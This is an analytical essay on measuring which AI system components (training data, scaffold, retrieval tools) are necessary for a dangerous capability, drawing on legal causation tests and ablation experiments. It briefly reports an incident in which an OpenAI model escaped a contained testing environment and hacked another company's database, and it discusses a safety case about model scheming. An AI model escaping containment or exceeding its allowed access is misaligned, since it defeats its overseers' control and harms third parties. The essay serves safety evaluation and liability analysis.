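# Measuring which components of an AI system are necessary for a dangerous capability

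## The components of an AI system and what "necessary" can mean

A general-purpose AI system is software that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and can carry out many tasks, from writing code to answering questions about chemistry. Some of these abilities could enable severe harm. A system that finds security flaws can help an attacker break into a network, and one that explains laboratory methods can help someone make a weapon. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) records that OpenAI described its models in February 2025 as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and reported in June 2026 that one of them could give such help.

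A dangerous capability has no single origin. Developers gather text, choose a mathematical structure, use computing power to train the model, train it further on narrower material, and wrap the result in software that can search the web or run commands. Each of these is a component, meaning a separable contributor to what the system can do. Two existing methods could help identify which components a dangerous capability depends on. Lawyers have long-standing tests for whether one thing caused another, and machine-learning researchers run experiments in which they remove or replace a part and measure again.

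Which components are necessary for a dangerous capability affects what developers should filter, what they should restrict and who is responsible for any resulting harm. If the capability depends on certain documents in the training data, a developer can leave them out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering the public a model trained on filtered data and keeping the fully capable one for trusted users. If the capability depends on a database that the system consults, the provider can limit access to the database instead. Different companies often supply different components, so a court dealing with an injury has to know whose contribution mattered. Liability usually requires a but-for cause, a factor without which the injury would not have occurred. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that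 such a cause is hard to prove because an AI supply chain involves many actors.

### From training data to a working system

Developers first collect training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet, then remove duplicates and some harmful material. The data supply the facts and patterns that a model can learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area even if it scores poorly on general benchmarks.

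The architecture is the high-level structure that organises a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most leading models use a variation of the transformer, a design that helps a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Ramakrishnan explains that improvements in architecture reduce the computing power ("compute") needed for a given level of performance. To some extent, then, a developer can reach the same performance with a better architecture or with more chips.

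Pretraining combines data, architecture and compute to produce a base model. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm repeatedly feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Learning to predict text well also gives the model other abilities. The models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked with in *Deep Ignorance* had no formal training in following instructions, but they could still pick the answer to a biology question out of a passage. Ramakrishnan's claim that a base model can only predict the next piece of a sequence is therefore too strong if taken literally.

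Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the base model. Developers may show it examples of good answers, or reward answers that people prefer. In a newer method, the model attempts many problems with checkable solutions, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Ramakrishnan credits this method with most of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from fine-tuning and from using more compute to write out longer reasoning before answering.

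The next component is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model. It includes the model's standing instructions, tools, memory, and the loop that feeds results back to it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The scaffold lets the model act. For example, a model that writes code can use a computer terminal to run it, read the error message and try again.

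Writers often leave it unclear whether they mean the model alone or the whole system. Google DeepMind published an argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in that argument meant only the language model or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sensibly recommends testing under several scaffolds to learn about the model, and treating the scaffold as part of the product when evaluating what is deployed.

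The last component is the human user, who supplies a goal, some skill, and, for a biological weapon, the physical labor and materials. A user can also replace another component. O'Brien and colleagues note that where a search tool would give a model information it lacks, a person could often use the same tool without the model.

Treating these components as separable is partly a convenience. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports the results of changing only the scaffold, with the model fixed, on *CORE-Bench*, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce published research results. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the rate at which the agent resorted to reading images was 3% under one scaffold and 62% under another. The paper concludes that the effects of the model and the scaffold can't be cleanly separated, because the scaffold limits the available approaches and the model determines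 how well the agent uses them.

### A score, a task and a threshold

Asking what a capability depends on requires first defining what counts as having it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin observed that evaluation had become a research field while this notion went unexamined. Researchers usually infer a capability from success at tasks that seem to require it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between a capability being absent, partly present and robustly present, and suggests stating the set of inputs on which the model is supposed to succeed.

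A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. A system S has the capability if it scores at least a stated threshold θ on a stated task T.

Companies' own thresholds are mostly looser than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy them. The review found that only one of the company's thresholds, for automated AI research, came close to a number. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict, and "significantly" is not that specific. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a system has the capability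 will also disagree about which components are necessary for it.

Even with an exact threshold, whether a component counts as necessary can depend on the number chosen. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) provides an example with a harmless ability. In its experiments, AI agents wrote scaffolds to help a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what other people know and believe. The model scored 0.489 without a scaffold. Across 72 runs with a scaffold, the average score was 0.764 and the best was 0.912. The thresholds below are invented for illustration.

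| Threshold | No scaffold (0.489) | Average scaffolded score (0.764) | Best scaffold (0.912) | How the scaffold looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | pass | pass | pass | unnecessary |
| 0.70 | fail | pass | pass | necessary, and a typical one will do |
| 0.90 | fail | fail | pass | necessary, and it must be a very good one |
| 0.95 | fail | fail | fail | no system in the table has the capability |

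The model and the scaffolds are the same in every row. The finding that "the scaffold was necessary" is incomplete without the threshold.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out what a model can already do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that evaluations can detect that a model has reached a threshold only if elicitation is sufficient. This matters even more when researchers remove a component and the score falls, because the remaining system may have lost the ability, or it may just need different prompts from the ones testers used.

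### Three questions about one component

People who ask whether a component is necessary may have any of these in mind:

- Does any system need the component in order to have the capability?
- Does this particular system have the capability because of the component?
- Did a particular harm happen because of the component?

A claim about every possible system is the most ambitious, and one counterexample defeats it. Google DeepMind's argument about scheming relied on a claim of this form, that a misaligned AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The outside reviewers pointed to two human errors that caused severe harm without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case involved an AI, so they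 do not refute the claim, but they undercut its premise that ordinary oversight keeps people from doing severe damage.

Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that a component is necessary, since an untested system may not need it. A mathematical proof can establish necessity for a limited class of systems. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train "student" models to do without a scaffold what a "teacher" did with one. Students of the same size performed worse than their teachers. Larger students, or students allowed longer reasoning, narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. The paper also proves, assuming a conjecture in complexity theory, that students restricted to short reasoning cannot express certain searches that a scaffold can carry out. A scaffold may therefore be necessary for a small model but not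 for a large one, so a finding about one system should not be generalized to all systems.

Whether a component caused a particular harm also depends on facts about the event itself. Suppose an attacker has a chatbot that can explain how to make a poison, but takes the recipe from a library book. The chatbot's capability played no part in the harm. Ramakrishnan reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's database. The incident shows that the system was capable of this, but to say which component was responsible, an investigator would need to know what the model and its tools did that day, and what the people in charge of containment failed to do. Intuition is a poor substitute for these facts. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* split an AI system into a language model and an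 agentic tool, and found that people judged the tool to be more of a cause. This result describes how people assign causes and doesn't measure either component.

American courts draw a similar line in cases about toxic substances. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, defines general causation as whether an exposure can cause the injury in anyone, and specific causation as whether it did so in the plaintiff. The match with AI components is imperfect, because something can cause an injury without being required for it. But the law helps explain why people treat the two questions as one. Sanders (2009) writes that every injury case needs proof of both kinds of causation, and that in many cases the same evidence proves both. After a car crash, a broken leg often has no other plausible cause, whereas a disease, like a capability, may have several.

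### Necessary, sufficient and "contributed most"

A component is necessary for a capability if the capability is never present without it, and sufficient if the capability is always present with it. For example, a system needs some way to send commands to a computer to carry out a cyberattack by itself. That access is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that cannot program could not carry out the attack even with a terminal. A component can also be sufficient without being necessary. Giving a model working attack code may be enough for it to pass a test, but a stronger model could have written the code itself.

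A component that is "enough" for a capability is enough only given everything else in the system. Hardly any component is sufficient alone, so it makes more sense to speak of sufficient sets. The NESS test in law is built on this idea. Under it, a cause is "a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions" (*AUDITA*, 2026).

A claim that one component "contributed most" compares the sizes of effects, and does not establish which components are necessary. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, researchers ran models under three scaffolds and measured what accounted for the variation between success and failure across 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The 0.3% measures the effect of exchanging one working scaffold for another, not the effect of removing the scaffold. Similarly, the model's share is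 only 2.7% even though a programming agent cannot work without a model.

A component can contribute a lot to a capability without being necessary for it. In the experiments with GPT-5.4-mini, the best scaffold added 0.423 to the score, but the model reached a threshold of 0.45 without it.

### A system with three components

A simplified system makes it possible to compare different tests of causation on the same facts. It has three components:

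- **B**, a competent base model, able to read and reason about technical material;
- **D**, specialist text on the dangerous subject in the model's pretraining data;
- **R**, a retrieval tool in the scaffold, which can fetch such text while the system is in use.

The rule for the capability is:

capability = B and (D or R)

In words, the system needs a competent base model and the specialist information from at least one of two places. B stands for the general competence the model gets from the rest of its training, so we can imagine removing D while leaving B intact.

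The rule has a fairly close counterpart in practice. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. The filtered models lacked this knowledge, but they did well on a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Because the researchers supplied the passage, the test assumed that a retrieval tool would find the right text, and answering such questions requires much less than making a weapon. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, still raises the concern, citing online retrieval as a way for a model to acquire a capability that its training left out.

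The example leaves out most of the complications of real systems. The task and the threshold stay fixed, each component is either fully present or fully absent, and removing one does not damage another. The unmodified system contains B, D and R, and it has the capability.

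## The but-for test and removing one component at a time

The usual legal test for whether one thing caused another is the but-for test. American courts often take their wording of it from the Restatement (Third) of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published this summary of injury law in 2010. Under section 26, conduct is a factual cause of harm "when the harm would not have occurred ..." (final text, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*).

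An outcome can have many but-for causes. Gorsuch (2020), writing for the US Supreme Court in an employment discrimination case, gave the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The collision would not have happened if either driver had avoided their mistake, so each mistake is a but-for cause. Gorsuch described the test as an experimenter might: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

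A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause. Kafker (2021) made this point for the highest court in Massachusetts in *Doull vs. Foster*, quoting a comment to section 26 that every harm has multiple factual causes, most of them of no significance to injury law. The same case shows how the test can rule out a cause. A nurse practitioner failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, and the patient later died of a disease linked to them. The jury found that the nurse was negligent but that the negligence did not cause the death. An expert for the defense had testified that the disease was probably months old by then and that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome.

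### Counterfactual dependence

Philosophers call the relation behind the but-for test counterfactual dependence. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, credit David Hume with first identifying it with causation, in 1739. Computer scientists now express it with a structural equation model, a list of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from the others. Background conditions, written *u*, stay fixed. An intervention, written C ← c′, sets the variable C to the value c′ and leaves every other equation unchanged.

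Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, gives the definition. An outcome E = e counterfactually depends on C = c when:

- C = c and E = e both hold in the actual situation *u*; and
- for some other value c′, the intervention C ← c′ gives E a value other than e.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, defines a but-for cause by the same two conditions. A single value c′ that changes the outcome is enough to meet the definition, even if other values would not change it.

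In the but-for test, everything downstream of the intervention can change in response. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, a 2026 paper, treats but-for causes as the special case of actual causes in which nothing else is held fixed. If a model loses some of its knowledge and starts searching the web more often, the test result includes the effect of whatever it finds.

A positive result on the but-for test is fairly reliable evidence that something is a cause. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the more elaborate definition that he and Pearl developed. Beckers calls the test "painfully inadequate" as a general definition, but his own definition still counts every but-for cause as a cause. Negative results are less reliable, because something can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway.

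### Ablation as a but-for test

An ablation is an experimental but-for test. Researchers remove or disable only one component, rerun the task and check whether the score still reaches the threshold. Beckers notes that scientists like causal models because interventions fit the way they already think about experiments.

Researchers have a large advantage over courts, which have to imagine what would have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a crewman who falls off a tugboat and drowns after someone has destroyed the life preserver. A court would have to judge whether anyone would have thought to use the preserver and would have thrown it far enough. Researchers can build the system without the component and test it a hundred times, although removing pretraining data means paying for another training run.

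Researchers still have to decide what "without the component" means. Suppose an AI system that repairs software faults fixes 85 out of 100 on a test, and the threshold is 70. Researchers want to know whether it needs the programming manuals in its training data, a scaffold that lets the model try each repair five times, or a search tool. In the table, which uses invented scores, changing what "without" means reverses the verdict on whether each component is necessary.

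| What the researchers decide | Component looks necessary | Component looks unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| What replaces the manuals | Unrelated web pages: 62 | Source code with comments: 74 |
| Whether compute stays equal without the scaffold | One attempt per fault: 30 | Five attempts per fault: 83 |
| Whether the developer may adapt the system after losing the search tool | Old instructions: 41 | Rewritten instructions: 76 |
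| What counts as losing the capability, if the score falls from 85 to 76 | Any fall | A fall below 70 |

The choice of replacement is a problem in court too. CALI's *Negligence*, a torts casebook, includes an Oregon case about a man who fell from the upper level of a county garbage station, which had a 14.5-foot drop. The court held that the lack of a warning sign made no difference, because he and his wife already knew about the drop and had discussed being careful. A fence might well have prevented the fall. So whether the county's failure to act made a difference depends on whether we imagine the county putting up a sign or a fence.

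Gilboa (2019), in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*, calls this problem causal underdetermination. A defendant could have acted reasonably in several ways, and the but-for test gives contradictory answers depending on which one the court compares with what happened. In one California case Gilboa discusses, the defense only had to disprove causation under one theory of what the defendant should have done, even if causation held under another. This is almost the reverse of the formal definition, under which one alternative that changes the outcome is enough to establish a cause.

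Gilboa suggests aggregating the alternatives. Suppose an injury would still have had a 60% chance of happening under one reasonable course of action and a 20% chance under another, and the defendant was equally likely to have taken either. The average is 40%, so the injury would probably have been avoided. A court that considered only the first course would have cleared the defendant. Averaging makes sense for a court that needs a single verdict, but researchers can report the score under each replacement. They should also name the replacements before seeing any scores. Gilboa warns that current practice encourages defendants to manipulate the comparison in retrospect, and a developer could do the same by trying several replacements and publishing only the most convenient one.

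Compute needs similar care, because removing a component often removes computing power too. In the table, the model fixes 30% of faults on a single attempt. If every fault is equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. So the system needs repeated attempts, but it doesn't need this scaffold to get them. The gain from repeating would usually be smaller, because real attempts tend to fail together on the hardest faults. Removing training data raises the same issue because it shortens the training run. Researchers can make up the volume by repeating the remaining text or adding new text, but either way they are replacing the removed text as well as removing it.

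Whether the developer may adapt the system should depend on the experiment's purpose. Suppose the system's instructions require the model to search before every repair. Without the search tool, the model wastes effort on failed searches, and rewriting one line of the instructions solves the problem. Someone who wants to know whether withdrawing the tool would make the system safe should allow the rewrite, because a determined user would make the same change. An investigator who wants to know what the tool contributed to a particular incident should leave the instructions as they were at the time.

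The definition of "loss" also needs to be coarse enough to be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach in American criminal law that considers whether the harm would have happened exactly as it did. If the harm is described in enough detail, almost anything that came before it counts as necessary for it. Similarly, if any fall in the score counts as a loss, almost every component will look necessary, including some whose removal changed the score only by chance. Whether a component is necessary can also depend on the time limit. If a system takes one hour with a tool and three hours without it, the tool is necessary under a two-hour limit but not under a one-day limit.

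### The verdict on the three-component system

In the simplified system, B, D and R represent the base model, specialist text and retrieval tool. Each equals 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is absent. K equals 1 if the system has the dangerous capability and 0 if it does not. The rule "B and (D or R)" then becomes K = min(B, max(D, R)).

| Intervention | Calculation | K |
|---|---|---|
| None | min(1, max(1, 1)) | 1 |
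| B ← 0 | min(0, max(1, 1)) | 0 |
| D ← 0 | min(1, max(0, 1)) | 1 |
| R ← 0 | min(1, max(1, 0)) | 1 |
| D ← 0 and R ← 0 | min(1, max(0, 0)) | 0 |

Only B is a but-for cause. Removing D alone or R alone changes nothing, although a system with neither of them fails.

Halpern analyses a forest fire with the same structure. Lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned down the forest, so neither is a but-for cause. Under Halpern's modified definition, the lightning and the match together are a cause of the fire, and each is only part of that cause. D and R are likewise a cause together, and each is only part of it.

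A developer who removed D, put it back and then removed R would see no change either time, and could easily but wrongly conclude that the capability does not depend on specialist text. Each result is still correct for someone who controls only one component. For example, a company that provides the retrieval tool would learn that withdrawing it would not end the capability while D remains.

If the developer filters D out of the pretraining data, the rule reduces to K = min(B, R), and R becomes a but-for cause even though the tool has not changed. An ablation result therefore applies only to the version of the system that researchers tested.

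Removing components in combination would reveal the dependence on D and R, but the number of experiments grows quickly. Testing ten components requires 10 experiments to remove each one individually, 45 to remove every pair, and 1,023 to cover every combination, including the single components and pairs.

### Does the test find too many causes?

Cutting off the electricity would also end the capability, so electricity is a but-for cause. In history, too, the but-for test counts too many things as causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on the timber in Scotland and on Henry VIII's obesity, but we would hesitate to call either a cause.

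One reply is to accept all these causes and sort them later, as American courts do by requiring a legal cause as well as a factual one. Kafker notes that courts can exclude a truly trivial cause at the legal stage. AI researchers have no established equivalent of that stage, so a list of every necessary condition would not help them much.

The more useful reply is to compare the component with a stated alternative. Schaffer argues in *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010) that the law already does this, because it requires a specific replacement for what happened, not just the absence of the cause. A researcher could likewise ask whether a model has a capability because its developer trained it on specialist text rather than on the same amount of general text. This approach rules out electricity, because nobody is considering a system without it.

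Choosing the alternative involves judging which ones are worth considering. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, accepts this and argues that what counts as a factual cause is partly a legal question. Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, disagrees and treats causation as a matter of fact, almost always separate from policy. For AI components, Broadbent seems right about the choice of comparison, but once researchers have made that choice, the score is a matter of fact.

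Specifying what replaces a component also makes the test of B, the competent base model, more useful. Removing B ends the system's harmless abilities along with the dangerous one, so finding that B is necessary gives a developer little to act on. Replacing B with a smaller or older model would show how much competence the dangerous task requires.

Lawyers also sometimes narrow what they remove. In one case, a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree fell there. The accident would not have happened without the journey, but the negligent part was the speeding, and arguably any other speed, faster or slower, would have avoided the tree. Researchers can similarly remove only a scaffold's ability to run code, rather than the whole scaffold.

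### Does it find too few?

Backups are a harder problem for the but-for test. In an example Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a but-for cause, even though she broke the bottle.

Courts face the same difficulty when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone. Kafker, following the Restatement, calls such cases "exceedingly rare", but that is a poor assumption for AI systems, because the same information may be in the training data, on the web and in the user's own files. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, could use a supplied passage in place of the missing training data.

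One way to rescue the but-for test is to describe the outcome more precisely. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the forest fire started can make the lightning and the match separate causes, and he sees this as an advantage if we care about the mechanism. For an AI system, we could treat answering from memory, which requires D, and answering with a retrieved document, which requires R, as different outcomes. The distinction is useful to a provider who can block a search but not a model's recall. Someone worried about a weapon has much less reason to care, since the system can help build it either way.

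Earlier Restatements used a looser test for these cases, which counted conduct as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Kafker's court abandoned this test as confusing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as circular and vague enough to let people rely on their intuitions. The test would be no clearer for D and R, since researchers would still need to decide what makes a contribution substantial. The third Restatement instead keeps the but-for test and adds a separate rule, section 27, for harms with more than one sufficient cause.

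## The NESS test and capabilities with more than one sufficient source

The NESS test is looser than the but-for test. Under it, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that some group of conditions was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that condition. It is still a cause if another group was also enough.

Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, traces the idea to David Hume and John Stuart Mill. Hume argued that people learn about causes by observing which events regularly follow which. Mill added that several groups of conditions can each be enough for the same result, even on the same occasion. In 1959 the legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré built a test for lawyers on this. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a similar one, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary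 part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, a short circuit that sets fire to a house is insufficient alone because it needs something flammable nearby, and the whole group of conditions is unnecessary because houses burn down for other reasons. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, point out that Mackie's account excludes causes in cases of overdetermination, so it would not help with D and R.

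Wright gave the test its present form in 1985. Hart and Honoré had apparently assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the outcome or sufficient to produce it without the competing causes. A New York case from 1904 shows why that is too strict. Twenty-six mills each released a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a landowner's property useless. No mill's sewage would have done any harm alone, and stopping any one mill probably would not have prevented the harm, but the mills together plainly caused it. Under Wright's definition, a condition is a cause if it was needed to make some group of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. In a group of mills just large enough to cause the stench, each mill is necessary for the group to be sufficient.

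### Finding the sufficient sets

For the three-component system, the first step is to check every combination of components that the system actually contains.

| Components present | Capability? | Minimal sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only one | no | – |
| D and R | no | – |
| B and D | yes | yes |
| B and R | yes | yes |
| B, D and R | yes | no, because either D or R could go |

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its members would make it insufficient. Requiring minimality excludes irrelevant conditions. Without this requirement, the color of the server's casing would count as a cause, because {B, D, color} is also sufficient.

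The second step is to find the NESS causes, which are the components that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. The sets are {B, D} and {B, R}, so B, D and R are all NESS causes. A but-for cause must belong to every minimal sufficient set, so only B is a but-for cause. The two tests agree when there is only one set, which is why the but-for test works in ordinary cases.

To end the capability, a developer must remove at least one member of every set, which means removing either B or both D and R. This reasoning assumes that adding a component never removes the capability. If the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, each set must also include the failure of that training.

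### Merged fires and late fires

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, which reached the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1920, a landowner claimed that sparks from a railway engine had started a bog fire that merged with other fires and destroyed his property. Fires that merge like this are duplicative causes, because each belongs to a sufficient set and helps to burn the property.

Preemption is different because only one of the sufficient causes takes effect. If one fire burns a house down before a second arrives, the second would have been enough to destroy the house but contributed nothing. Wright deals with this by requiring that every step in the causal process actually happened. One of those steps is that the fire reaches the house while it is still standing, which the second fire did not do.

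One component of an AI system can preempt another in the same way. Suppose a user asks for a dangerous procedure, and the model answers from memory without calling its search tool. The tool would have been a cause only if the model had sent a query, received a page containing the procedure and based its answer on that page. None of this happened, so B and D caused the answer and R did not. If the model had also looked up the procedure and based its answer on both its memory and the page, D and R would have been duplicative causes.

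Preemption happens in a particular run, but a capability persists between runs. The rule "B and (D or R)" describes what the system could do, so R supports the capability even if the system has never searched for anything. Someone deciding whether to release the system should therefore consider the unused tool, although someone investigating what caused a particular harm can rule it out.

Ablation cannot distinguish preemption from duplicative causation. For example, two systems may have the same three components, but one always searches and combines the results with information from its memory, while the other searches only when its memory fails.

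| | Always searches | Searches only if memory fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | succeeds | succeeds |
| D removed | succeeds | succeeds |
| R removed | succeeds | succeeds |
| D and R removed | fails | fails |
| Searches logged with nothing removed | one | none |

The ablation results are identical because each removal creates a new run, in which the system may behave differently. Removing D from the second system makes it search, which it did not do in the original run. The difference appears only in the log of the original run.

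If a complete log contains no search, the search tool did not contribute, but this does not prove that the model relied on D. The model could have worked out the procedure from general knowledge or found it in a file the user supplied. A logged search is evidence that the tool contributed, but not proof, because the model may have ignored the page it found.

The legal scholar Jane Stapleton proposed a "targeted but-for" test that resembles a series of ablations. An investigator removes other factors one by one, checking after each removal whether the outcome would still happen but would stop if the factor being tested were also removed. If this is true at any point in any order of removal, the factor played a role. To test D, we first remove R, and the capability remains. Removing D then ends it, so D played a role. Reversing the order shows that R did too.

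Wright objects that Stapleton's test counts preempted factors as causes. Suppose Bob poisons Mary's tea, but Dave shoots her dead before she drinks it. If we remove the shot, Mary still dies, and if we then remove the poison, she lives, so the test counts the poison as a cause even though she never drank it. Stapleton added a rule against removing any factor that had completely preempted the one being tested. Wright calls this circular, because an investigator would already have to know which factor preempted which.

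Wright's objection holds for Mary's death and for any single run of an AI system. But Stapleton's method is a good test of what a capability depends on, because it finds the backup that would keep the capability going and researchers can carry it out on real systems.

Describing the outcome more precisely can sometimes make the but-for test work, but it helps less here. Wright argues that this assumes the answer, because anyone who describes a death as "death by two bullets" has already decided that both bullets contributed. By the same method, pink suspenders would be a cause of "death while wearing pink suspenders", and a search tool would be a cause of "answering with a search tool installed" even if the system never used it.

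### Section 27 and the courts

Under Section 27 of the third Restatement, when each of several acts would alone have caused the same harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) quotes this rule and criticizes the official comment that extends it. By analogy, D and R both count as causes of the capability, because either would have given it to the system without the other.

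The words "at the same time" exclude the fire that arrives late, but not every preempted factor. In a variation on the tea case, Wright supposes that the poison would have killed Mary at the same moment the bullet did. Read literally, section 27 would make the poison a cause of her death. This coincidence is unlikely in a murder but could be common in software, where a model may take about as long to answer from memory as to search.

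Comment f, which Weigand criticizes, introduces the NESS test. Under this test, an act can be a cause even if it was sufficient only in combination with other acts. In the Restatement's illustration, seven defendants each release one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to cause the injury. Training data could work similarly. Suppose a model learns a fact if at least five documents state it, and its training data contains seven such documents. There are 21 minimal sufficient sets of five documents, and each document belongs to 15 of them, so all seven are NESS causes. The model would still learn the fact if any one or two of the documents were removed.

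Courts have accepted the rule about merged fires more readily than the comment. *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (Fischer, 1992) describes a federal appeal about a patient who took two drugs and suffered retinal damage that either drug could have caused. The trial judge had told the jury to use the but-for test. The appeals court reversed, comparing the drugs to the two fires. But *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn) notes that few modern cases apply *Anderson*, perhaps because forensic evidence rarely shows that two causes were simultaneous. When Kohn wrote, the American Law Institute was debating whether to deny compensation if the other cause was innocent.

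Comment f has less support. Weigand found little precedent for it, and as of 2019 no appellate court in Massachusetts had adopted the third Restatement's approach to factual causation. One federal appeals court accepted the idea of causal sets in *June v. Union Carbide* (2009), a case about cancer and hazardous substances, but required that the set would in fact have caused the injury, not merely that it could have. For an AI system, this means showing that B and R together reach the threshold, rather than assuming that a search tool would find the right text. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly do once they know of it, but he is describing how his own test has been received.

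Lawyers disagree about what *Anderson* required. Weigand reads it as requiring the landowner to prove that the railway's fire alone would have been enough to cause the damage. Wright says the landowner had to prove only that the fire was a material or substantial factor. The jury instruction that Weigand reproduces supports Wright, since it uses those words and does not mention sufficiency.

### Contributors that barely matter

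Weigand, a practicing lawyer, worries that comment f makes people liable for conduct that was neither necessary for the harm nor enough to cause it. Section 36 of the Restatement partly answers this by excusing a defendant whose conduct was only a trivial part of a sufficient set. The exception applies only to overdetermined harms, so someone who releases a small amount of water into a large spring flood can still be liable if that water makes the difference between damage and no damage.

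Section 36 limits who is liable but does not change the finding of causation. Each of the seven documents is a NESS cause in the same sense as the base model, even though the base model supports a wide range of abilities and each document only repeats a fact found in the other six. Ranking these components requires a measure of how much each one contributes, such as the Shapley value.

The test can also give different answers depending on how finely we divide the components. Suppose a house burns down if the fires reaching it have a combined size of at least 8, and fires of size 10 and 1 merge. The large fire is enough alone, but Wright still counts the small one as a cause, because we can truthfully describe the large fire as "at least 7", and a fire of size 7 would have needed the small one to reach 8. Fischer notes that Mark Kelman called this extension of the test "hopelessly vague".

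In Beckers's formal version of the test, the result depends on how we choose the variables. If the large fire is a single variable with the value 10, the small fire is not a cause. If we represent the large fire as ten fires of size 1, the small fire and any seven of them form a minimal sufficient set, so the small fire is a cause. Similarly, a small collection of training documents may look redundant beside one large dataset but become a cause once researchers list the dataset's documents individually. Researchers should therefore fix their list of components before they apply the test, and report it with the result.

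### The NESS test in equations

Beckers builds the formal version from structural equations, in three steps:

- A set of conditions is **sufficient** for an outcome if the outcome's own equation then produces it, whatever values the other variables take.
- A condition is a **direct NESS cause** if it and some other actual conditions are sufficient together, and those other conditions are not sufficient without it.
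- A condition is a **NESS cause** if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the outcome.

To apply this to the system that searches only when its memory fails, we need two more variables. M equals 1 if the model answers from memory, and S equals 1 if it answers by searching.

- M = min(B, D)
- S = min(B, R, 1 − M)
- K = max(M, S)

Here K represents success in one run. When B, D and R all equal 1, M = 1, S = 0 and K = 1. D is a direct cause of M = 1, because B and D together guarantee it and B alone does not. M = 1 guarantees K = 1, so a chain leads from D to the outcome. R is not a cause, because it can affect K only through S, and S = 0 did not contribute to K = 1. The shorter rule, K = min(B, max(D, R)), gives the same value of K for every combination of components, but it has no variable for which process ran.

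Halpern and Pearl start from counterfactual dependence instead. Under their 2005 definition, C is a cause of E if E would depend on C after we set certain other variables to chosen values, provided those settings pass a series of checks. In the shorter rule, K depends on D when we set R to 0, so D is a cause. Halpern's later modification lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. R is actually 1, so D fails the test on its own, and D and R count as a cause only together.

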